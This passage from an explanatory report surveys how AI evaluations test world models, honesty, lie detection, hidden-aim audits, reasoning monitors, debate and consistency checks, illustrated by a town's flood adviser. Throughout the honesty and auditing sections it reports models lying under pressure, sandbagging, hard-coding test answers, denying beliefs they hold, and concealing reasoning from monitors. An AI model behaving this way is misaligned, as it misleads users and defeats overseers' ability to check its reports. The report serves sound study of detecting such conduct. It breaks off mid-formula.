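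The two best of 11 video models each produced both correct endings in 32% of pairs. One of them, MiniMax-H3, got 66% of individual clips right. Together, these figures imply that it showed the same ending twice in every pair it failed, so one of the two clips was right. A model that ignored the hidden fact could score 50% on clips and 0% on pairs. MiniMax-H3 got 64% of pairs right when the researchers also told it how the clip should end, and 92% when a separate program applied the rules, kept track of the hidden facts and gave it detailed instructions. An AI judge scored the clips.

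Video models also have trouble with events that continue out of sight. If the camera turns away from a filling bath, the bath should be fuller when the camera turns back. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) reports that models including Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro succeeded on fewer than 10% of such tasks.

*WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared six interactive systems with a physics simulator by giving both the same sequence of actions. In one scene, a rolling ball should hit a beam and set off a row of dominoes. The direction of motion in videos from Google's Project Genie matched the simulator almost exactly, but the whole chain of events happened correctly in only 3 of 15 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. Across the tests, the systems generally kept their pictures sharp and responded to controls but got quantities such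 as momentum wrong.

A language model can also write out its world model as a program or a table of rules that people can read. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to do this for nine simple games, listing the players, the possible situations, the actions and the probability of each result. Of 135 attempts, 134 ran and passed a check for internal consistency, but only 28 matched the researchers' own version of the game.

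The most common fault was added structure. For one game, Claude Opus 5 invented bid sizes that the instructions had explicitly ruled out, which changed the strategies available to the players. A planning program would have found the best strategy for the wrong game without reporting an error, but a person who read the rules could have spotted the extra bids.

Not every mismatch was a mistake. The score penalised models for describing a game in more or less detail than the researchers had. All five language models also disagreed with the reference on some of the same games, which suggests that those games had several reasonable descriptions. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results probably understate what the models can do.

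Choosing a reference is harder outside games. Djaffal and colleagues also used scenarios such as a robot arranging seats at a corporate dinner, where no single description is correct. Naming the country changed the structure that most of the models wrote, and nobody could tell from the rules alone which version was right. The results of automated checks for the important elements barely changed.

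### What carries over to large models

Small models trained only on chess moves or taxi routes differ from large language models. A large model has been trained on the rules of chess as well as many games, and it can reason before it answers or write a program to check its moves. Failure rates from small models are therefore weak evidence about large ones, but some of the patterns have appeared in both.

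In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in each of 1,500 chess positions. A third of the positions were common in expert games, a third came from random play, and a third had pieces scattered over the board in ways that almost never occur. The models saw the full position, so they did not have to track earlier moves. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all proposed illegal moves far more often in the strange positions, although the same rules apply there. More reasoning improved GPT-5's play. Newer models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but the result supports Balogh and Jelasity's finding that a model can do well in familiar positions despite a poor grasp of the rules.

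Other experiments support the same conclusion but used models that are now old. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in a set, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about what could follow. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, judged models by the legal moves their predicted chess positions would allow, and found that the models failed to track positions accurately over long games. In a small test the same year, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a few force measurements from simulated orbits, without saying what the numbers were. Most of the models' estimates of the missing values were poor. This shows only that the models didn't recognise that Newton's law applied, since all three could state it.

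A large model may also have to learn an unfamiliar world while using it. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let people and AI models explore 43 small grid worlds without a goal, then asked them to fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice when the rules had changed, or plan how to reach a target. The 517 people did substantially better than five leading models of the time. Warrier and colleagues attribute this to differences in how people and models explored and revised their beliefs. A flood adviser would need to explore and revise its beliefs well in a valley that people keep altering.

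These results are consistent with the theorem that competent agents reveal an accurate model of their world, because a system that fails after a detour or a strange opening does not meet the theorem's definition of competence.

### Testing without the full rules

All these experiments need someone who already knows the right answer. Balogh and Jelasity's strongest opponent needed a program that could recognise illegal replies before it could search for them, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 method can test only for a world model that the researchers specify in advance. The method, like Lu and colleagues' certification procedure, can therefore confirm that the flood adviser models the river correctly only where the council already knows how the river behaves.

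Researchers can still use a world whose rules are known to measure how often a probe, a benchmark score or a search for failures gives false reassurance. The results so far suggest that an auditor should give little weight to a system's high rate of acceptable next steps, and more to a search that finds no errors when the opponent running it has found errors in similar systems before.

An engineer could also write a simulator of an imaginary valley, describe the valley to the adviser and compare the adviser's predictions with the simulator's. Good results would show that the adviser can reason about a fully described valley, but not that it has the right facts about the real one. The simulator might also share the adviser's mistakes about how real rivers behave.

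The tests of structure can be adapted more directly, because they don't always require knowing the right answer. The council may know that two descriptions refer to the same situation without knowing what will happen in it. If the adviser gives a flood risk of 1% when the clerk lists the week's rainfall by day and 4% when the clerk gives the same figures in a table, at least one answer is wrong. The council may also know the direction of an effect but not its size. Draining the marsh should raise the flood risk estimate for the meadow, and an adviser whose estimate stays the same has probably ignored the marsh.

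An auditor could search for the descriptions that produce the worst contradictions, much as the strongest chess opponent searched for illegal moves. Any contradiction would prove a fault, but finding none would prove much less, because an adviser can be consistent and still wrong.

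## Experiments on whether systems say what they believe

Suppose an auditor finds that the flood adviser put the risk on the meadow at 1% in one conversation and 4% in another. The adviser's world model may be muddled, or it may be clear and the adviser may have reported it faithfully in only one of the conversations. The council needs better data about the valley in the first case and a way of asking that gets an honest answer in the second. It can't work out which problem it has from a test that only counts correct answers.

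### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty, according to Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*. A model that has learned more facts scores higher on such tests even if it is just as willing as before to say things it believes to be false. MASK keeps the two apart by comparing the true answer (T), the model's belief (B) and what the model states under pressure (S):

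- The model is accurate if B = T.
- It lies if S ≠ B and it intends someone to believe S.

Each of the benchmark's 1,500 cases concerns a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%), and puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure used, which include giving the model private facts and encouraging it to tell the user something else, asking it to stand by an earlier falsehood, and asking it to continue a draft that contains a falsehood.

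To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask it about the same claim three times without pressuring it. For yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they conclude that the model has no belief about the claim and do not count its statement as a lie. An AI judge extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the results. The researchers also labelled 150 cases by hand, and their labels matched the results of this process 86.4% of the time.

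The published lying rates ranged from 26.6% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, but newer models have replaced these, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). People who notice that a system's factual answers are improving therefore can't assume that its honesty is improving too. Instructing models to be honest and truthful was not enough to fix the problem, as it raised the honesty scores of two small Llama models by only 12 and 9 percentage points.

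The honesty score counts evasive replies as honest. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or shown no clear belief in at least 27%. A council that gets a vague answer about the meadow learns nothing from it, even though the system hasn't lied.

Many cases also ask the model to write something false for other people to read, such as a press statement. The researchers assume, without checking, that the model intends to mislead in these cases. A model that agrees to write a misleading press statement might still answer its own user's questions honestly. However, there is some evidence that the models recognised their statements as false. When GPT-4o was asked afterwards, out of character, whether it had lied, its answers matched the researchers' labels 83.6% of the time.

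The honesty score compares S only with B. This is the design's most useful feature for the council, because researchers could test honesty about extreme floods, where nobody knows T. But the test works only if neutral questions reveal what the system believes, so MASK can detect dishonesty only when it varies with the situation. A system that always reports what people would conclude, like the human simulator in the vault, would give the same false answer with and without pressure and be scored as honest.

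### Four lie detectors

Lie detectors look for signs of lying other than contradictory answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared four of these detectors at Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Detector | How it works | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | Another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the written reasoning and the answer and rates its confidence that the model is lying from 0 to 10 | Outputs, including the reasoning |
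| Apollo probe | A probe reads the model's activations as it gives its answer | Weights and activations |
| Did-You-Lie probe | The tester asks "did you lie?", and a probe reads the activations behind the "yes" or "no" | Weights and activations |
| Unrelated questions | The tester asks 50 yes-or-no questions about other things, and a classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no" | Output probabilities |

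They scored each detector by its balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of lies it flags + share of honest answers it clears) / 2

A detector that flags nothing scores 0.5, as does one that flags answers at random.

The researchers first tested the detectors on lies they had prompted. They chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then gave it one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying, through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. They tested 31 models with downloadable weights, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters in size. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

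More capable models were not harder to catch, but this is only limited reassurance because nobody had told the models to hide anything from the judge that read their reasoning. The judge also depends heavily on having reasoning to read. Its balanced accuracy was 0.98 on Kimi K2.6, a recent reasoning model, and 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that answers without reasoning first.

A council has more reason to worry about dishonesty that comes from training, such as when a developer rewards an adviser for pleasing its users. Testing detectors on this kind of dishonesty is harder, because a model that has learned to say something false may not be lying. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. It might have come to believe this, or it might produce the words as a reflex, without believing anything that contradicts them.

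They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. The strongest example of this was the model from Cywiński and colleagues' study that used the fact that its user was female while denying that it knew the user's gender. Even that model assumed the user was male in 23% of new situations.

Cooney and colleagues therefore made 13 model organisms of their own from two versions of the Chinese model Qwen, and searched their written reasoning for each hidden belief. The models' habits included deliberately doing badly at mathematics in English, inventing citations about AI safety, and steering users away from harming animals. Some knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. One of these believed that its user was a woman. When it translated a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it reasoned that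 the user was female and chose the feminine "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the answer but should deny it, and replied that it had no information.

The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief. They also tested some of the models in situations unlike their training. There, the gender models based on one version of Qwen acted on their belief in 60% of cases and those based on the other in 78%, while the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming in 94%. A rate below 100% need not mean the belief was missing, since a model could often answer suitably without using it.

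| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Two of the three detectors that don't read the reasoning had fallen to about chance performance. The Apollo probe still gave a lie a higher score than an honest answer about 75% of the time, compared with 91% for prompted lies, so it had kept some of the signal. But its cut-off between "lie" and "honest" was in the wrong place. An auditor would need known examples of the model's lies to correct the cut-off, and in a real audit there may be none.

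Cooney and colleagues also prompted an ordinary Qwen model to keep the gender secret. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did no better than chance on that model either, so they fail to detect this style of lie even when the model has not been trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training weakened it.

The judge that reads the reasoning did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This figure is inflated because the researchers kept only the responses in which the belief was visible in the reasoning. The test left out models that lie without writing anything revealing, and the judge would probably do much worse on those.

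### Knowing the belief before testing the detector

The judge's advantage comes from a circularity in every such experiment. To measure how often a detector catches lies, researchers need statements they know are lies, so they must already know what the model believes. Finding that out is itself a form of lie detection. The test therefore includes only lies that some method could already expose, but the lies that matter most in an audit may be ones no method exposes.

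Researchers can reduce the problem by establishing the belief in one way and testing the detector in another. The French translation is good evidence that the model believes its user is a woman, and it does not depend on the model's answer when asked. Cooney and colleagues list two other kinds of evidence, the model's internals and its training, and consider none of the three sufficient alone. They also note that nobody knows whether a belief that shows up in one way becomes easier to detect in others. If it does, even detectors that never see the reasoning will look better in these tests than they are.

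The council could use the idea behind the translation. If the adviser puts the flood risk on the meadow at 1%, the clerk could start a new conversation and ask it for an evacuation plan for the whole town. If the adviser sent the first boats to the meadow, ahead of streets it had rated at 2%, the council would have a reason to doubt the 1%. The choice might have an innocent explanation, such as a lack of roads, so the clerk would have to ask about that too.

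The difficulty of establishing what a model believes also makes earlier results harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B, which many studies have used to make model organisms, confessed to each of four hidden habits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have any of them. The Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A confession from a model like Llama is therefore weak evidence that it has the habit.

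### What a detector would have to achieve

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among several in an audit. A detector could be useful even if it responded only to something that tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehaviour. People mainly want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes, and a model might have a harmful aim that it could not report even if honest.

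The strong hope is that detectors will let people say with confidence what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% chance it does not believe it has a certain goal. The argument for this is that a model may need to be aware of a harmful goal to pursue it consistently without being caught. Evidence that a model believes it has such a goal could then be a better guide to its future behaviour than one bad action, which might have been a mistake.

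Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model does or does not have a hidden aim. The model denies having one, and a lie detector classifies the denial as honest. If the detector is right 65% of the time about both lies and honest answers, there is a 35% chance that the model has the aim. That chance falls to 18% if the detector is 82% accurate, and to 5% if it is 95% accurate. Asking again would help only if the detector's errors were independent, and a detector that misses a model's lie about a particular belief once will probably miss it again.

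Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from fulfilling the strong hope, while the weak hope remains plausible. Even that conclusion rests on models that nobody had trained to evade the detectors, and the detectors could do worse outside tests if models lie more clumsily when they recognize that they are being tested. Small technical choices can also change the results substantially. An earlier study reported that the Apollo probe caught 96% of lies in one set of role-playing tests while wrongly flagging only 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the cut-off, and the probe caught 73.2% once this was corrected.

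### What access to internals added

Auditors can look for a hidden aim without deciding whether any particular statement is a lie. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted aim of exploiting biases in the automated systems that score models' answers. The model refused to reveal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the aim was, and three found it. The fourth team could only prompt the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. That team's failure does not show whether the weights or the training data mattered, and it might have failed even with both.

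People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could start afresh each time. They made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The investigator questioned each model, sometimes with extra tools, and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, a generous standard. The researchers repeated each investigation 16 times.

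With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Three black-box tools worked best, raising the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and collected the replies. One tool supplied the opening words of the tested model's reply, another made the tested model write the user's next message, and the third had it continue plain text outside any conversation. Without the second model, the same three techniques made no difference, partly because the investigator often didn't use them.

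Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped much less, and how much depended on the kind of model under investigation.

| How the model learned its hidden behaviour | How strongly it resisted confessing | Average change in success from tools that use internals |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing the behaviour | Less | +6.7 percentage points |
| From examples of the behaviour | Less | About zero |
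| From documents describing the behaviour | More | −3.5 points |
| From examples of the behaviour | More | −3.8 points |

Extra information can make an investigator worse. One of the tools pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. The model then often claimed to have faults it did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. The overall success rate with this tool was only 22.3%.

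In other cases the investigator had the evidence but failed to understand it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can name, identified a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never found the cheating.

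Access to a model's internals did sometimes help. For one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in only 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, but in 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. With two of the black-box tools, however, it found the bias in 15. For the models that flattered Anthropic's staff, none of the internal tools helped, but making the model write the user's messages worked nearly every time. The invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

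Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator might make better use of internals. The main results of Sheshadri and colleagues come from models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues observe that AuditBench checks only that the models show their behaviours, not that they believe they have them. This limitation matters little for the weak hope, since an auditor who discovers a behaviour has learned something useful whether or not the model believes it has that behaviour.

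Black-box access is not always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, in which it failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The best tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' own study also needed more access than a chat window gives. The council has only chat, like one of the investigators in that study. On the most resistant models trained from examples, however, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

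### How far to trust written reasoning

The reasoning judge did well in these experiments, and a model's written reasoning is much easier for people to understand than its activations. The value of that reasoning depends on whether the model writes down what drives its answer. Cooney and colleagues trained their models on examples that included reasoning, so the models might have learned to write about the hidden belief without using it. That is one reason the researchers also tested the models in unfamiliar situations.

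Training could also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. If a developer penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned taking a shortcut, the model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and the second may well be easier. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would see the same improvement in both cases.

Google says in its safety report that it avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their written reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *Gemini 4 Argon*, suspects that indirect pressure may still be making reasoning harder to monitor.

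For these reasons, incriminating reasoning is much stronger evidence than innocent reasoning. If the adviser wrote "the risk is about 3%, but the council wants to build, so I will say 1%", the council would have very good reason to distrust the 1%. Reasoning without such a sentence would be only mildly reassuring, and less so if the developer had ever penalised sentences like it. The council can't tell that from the reasoning and would have to ask the developer. Many users can't see the full reasoning at all.

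A model also has less room to hide what it is doing when a task is hard enough that it needs to write out a long calculation. Mowshowitz summarises Google's findings on Gemini 4 Argon by saying that its reasoning is readable by default, and that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, but does worse on hard tasks as a result. Working out how a river will respond to three days of rain on frozen ground may require a long written calculation, but an adviser could still change 3% to 1% at the end without writing down why.

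## Experiments in which people judge claims they cannot check directly

Most people have no lie detector to apply to an AI system's answer, so they read the explanation and decide whether it is convincing. Developers often train models on such judgements, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this training can teach a model to persuade people even when it is wrong.

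The researchers trained models to answer questions and write programs. For comparison, they used a perfect reward, which a model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Training with this reward made the models more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The answers' explanations were generally unconvincing, and people often marked those answers "unsure". A council that judged advisers by their explanations might therefore choose the less accurate of two.

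*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how well language models argue for true and false claims. When people were unsure of the answer, true and false arguments were equally persuasive. False arguments were less persuasive to people who were already confident in the correct answer. But people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of initial answers were both confident and correct.

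People therefore need checks that depend less on how convincing a single answer sounds. They can have two systems argue, look for contradictions, ask another system, or demand a proof that a computer can check.

### Debate

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less knowledgeable judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, reasoning that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

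Suppose one copy of the flood adviser argues that the meadow has a 1% chance of flooding each year, and another argues that the chance is 3%. The second copy points out that a landowner has drained the marsh above the mill. The clerk can't assess either copy's model of the river, but can walk up the valley and look at the marsh.

Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had debaters argue about a text the judges could not read, and the judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers.

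Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, and found smaller gains from debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage of debate in the earlier experiments shrank when judges could read the text themselves. Some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judges lacked.

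People may also begin with strong opinions about a claim. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges with differing beliefs about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while AI judges imitating people with such beliefs reached 78.5%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, taking three short turns each.

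| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate is less impressive than it looks. The judges started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so a method that only made them abandon their first opinions and guess would also have helped. The percentages come from 92 judges, so their true accuracy after a debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. The people with a single adviser started at 51%, so they had fewer mistakes to correct.

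Judges' confidence after the debate was more useful. Those who rated it at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. Voting produced the best results, while letting people discuss the debate brought no improvement.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation from a slightly different experiment. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly by making judges accept fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better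 than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them.

Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The clerk may therefore only need to ask a second system for its best objection to the 1% figure and then check that objection.

Debate fails if the judge can't check the decisive point, or if neither debater knows it. If an adviser's records end before the landowner drained the marsh, two copies of that adviser will both leave out the drainage. Debaters may also learn to exploit their judges. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment in which this happened, although training with a weaker AI judge also improved accuracy in mathematics. In another experiment, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback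 did. Reward hacking means that a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Debate may therefore reduce, but not eliminate, the problem that Wen and colleagues found.

### Looking for contradictions

A judge who can't tell which of several answers is true can sometimes show that they are not all true. Suppose the clerk asks the adviser four questions in separate conversations, so that it cannot adjust its later answers to fit the earlier ones:

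| Question | Adviser's answer |
|---|---|
| Will there be heavy rain this month? | 30% |
| If there is heavy rain, will the meadow flood? | 20% |
| If there is no heavy rain, will the meadow flood? | 1% |
| Will the meadow flood this month? | 10% |

The first three answers imply that the chance of a flood is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067, or 6.7%

so the fourth can't also be right. The clerk has found an error without knowing anything about rivers. However, the arithmetic doesn't show where the error is. Lowering the last figure to 6.7% would remove the contradiction, but so would raising the chance of heavy rain to 47%.

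Sometimes a contradiction also shows the minimum size of the error. If water can't reach the church without first covering the meadow, a flood at the church can't be more likely than one on the meadow. An adviser that gives 5% for the church and 3% for the meadow must be wrong by one percentage point or more about at least one of them.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes checking whether a system's answers are consistent with each other when the system may be better than people at a task. The researchers found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse again, which is impossible for a record. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal history. These systems are old, but the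 tests still work on new ones because they don't require anyone to know the best chess move or next decade's records.

The tests are only as good as the rules behind them. Nobody can dispute the rule about records, but the rule about bail depends on a judgement about what should be legally relevant, and the rule about the church depends on the terrain.

Passing such tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 20% with heavy rain and 1% without, but the adviser gives 10% and 0.5% because it assumes that the marsh still holds back water. If it also gives 3.35% for the month as a whole, its answers fit together perfectly:

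0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.0335

All three flood estimates are half what they should be, yet they are consistent with one another. The rules of probability allow many coherent sets of answers, most of which don't match the river. The human simulator in the vault could also pass a coherence test by consistently describing a room in which the diamond is safe. If developers rewarded a system for avoiding contradictions, it might learn to give more coherent answers without learning anything more about the world.

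### Asking another AI system

As Goldman argued, a second system's agreement is evidence that the first is right only if the second would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. Researchers have measured how often AI systems make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on a widely used collection of benchmarks. When two models from different companies both got a question wrong, they typically gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options on a four-option question, they would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, pairs from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, so consulting a second company's model is less of a safeguard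 than it seems.

Another measure covers the cases in which only one model is wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a version of it:

shared-error rate = (cases where both give the same wrong answer) / (cases where at least one is wrong)

In the 2025 comparison this rate was about 24%. The 60% figure and the overall agreement rate of 69% allow a rough estimate of how useful a second opinion is. If the two models are equally accurate, these averages imply that each is right about 71% of the time.

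| Second model | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 83% | 34% | 2.4 | 86% |
| Independent, with four options | 71% | 10% | 7.5 | 95% |

When the models agree, the chance that their answer is right rises from 71% to 86%. But 14% of the agreed answers are still wrong, nearly three times the share expected if the models made their mistakes independently.

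Newer studies also suggest that models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote could have done worse just because the other models were weaker, so the 87% figure is better evidence of shared errors. A smaller study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed on six of 46 difficult science questions. The models were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, though the sample is too small to show how common this is.

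Letting AI judges talk to each other can make their answers worse. Carro and colleagues put AI judges on panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, 16.5% of minority judges with the right answer abandoned it, while only 8.6% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. When the panels mixed different models, 11.1% abandoned a right answer and 27.8% corrected a wrong one, so discussion favoured the right answer.

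Disagreement among models is often more useful than agreement, because it shows the user which questions need a closer look. On 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a user who sees 15 answers can't tell which one. If four systems put the risk on the meadow at 1% and a fifth puts it at 3%, the council should ask the fifth for its reasons before going with the majority.

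### Machine-checked proof

People can accept some claims without having to trust the source. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking. Someone writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from the earlier ones. The kernel applies the same test whether the steps came from a professor or from an AI model that tends to produce answers its users like.

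Proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, allow people to know that a result is correct before they understand why. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how well mathematicians have "digested" them. Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Their proof is readable and has a Lean version. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Their strategy is clear, but the written proof needs more work. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, exists only as Lean code.

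That code runs to 17 million lines. A day after its release, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on the basis of four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
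3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid, according to Lean's own kernel and several separately written checkers.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains that AI-generated code needs such checks because Lean's kernel has had a soundness bug, and an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might exploit another. Using several checkers reduces this risk because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. An extra assumption hidden in the 17 million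 lines could have made a false theorem provable.

People still have to do the first check, because a proof-checking kernel cannot determine whether a formal statement captures the question mathematicians meant to ask. But checking one statement is far easier than reading the whole proof.

An AI system might prove that Mill Street stays dry in the engineer's simulator whenever the inflow is below a certain level. Lean could confirm the proof, but not that the embankment is as high as the plans specify or that the marsh still exists. The proof shows only what follows from the simulator's equations and inputs, so somebody would still have to go to the river to find out whether those equations and inputs describe it.

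The fluid proofs have the same limit. Real rivers don't reach infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Proof ‘Blows Up’ Centuries-Old Fluid Equations* (2022) describes a blowup as a failure of the equations, which produce nonsensical values and can no longer predict what the fluid will do. Alpöge and Buckmaster therefore proved something about the equations used to describe fluids. Only measurements could show whether those equations become unreliable in any flood that the town could face.

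### What a proved result means in practice

People may also need experts to explain what a correct theorem means for a decision. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. An internal Claude model found the results, and Anthropic released Lean versions of the main claims, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

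The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, assessed what this meant for the standards. As CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains, a lattice of this kind has k components, each of size n. If k is fixed, the time the attack needs grows as

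n^O(log n)

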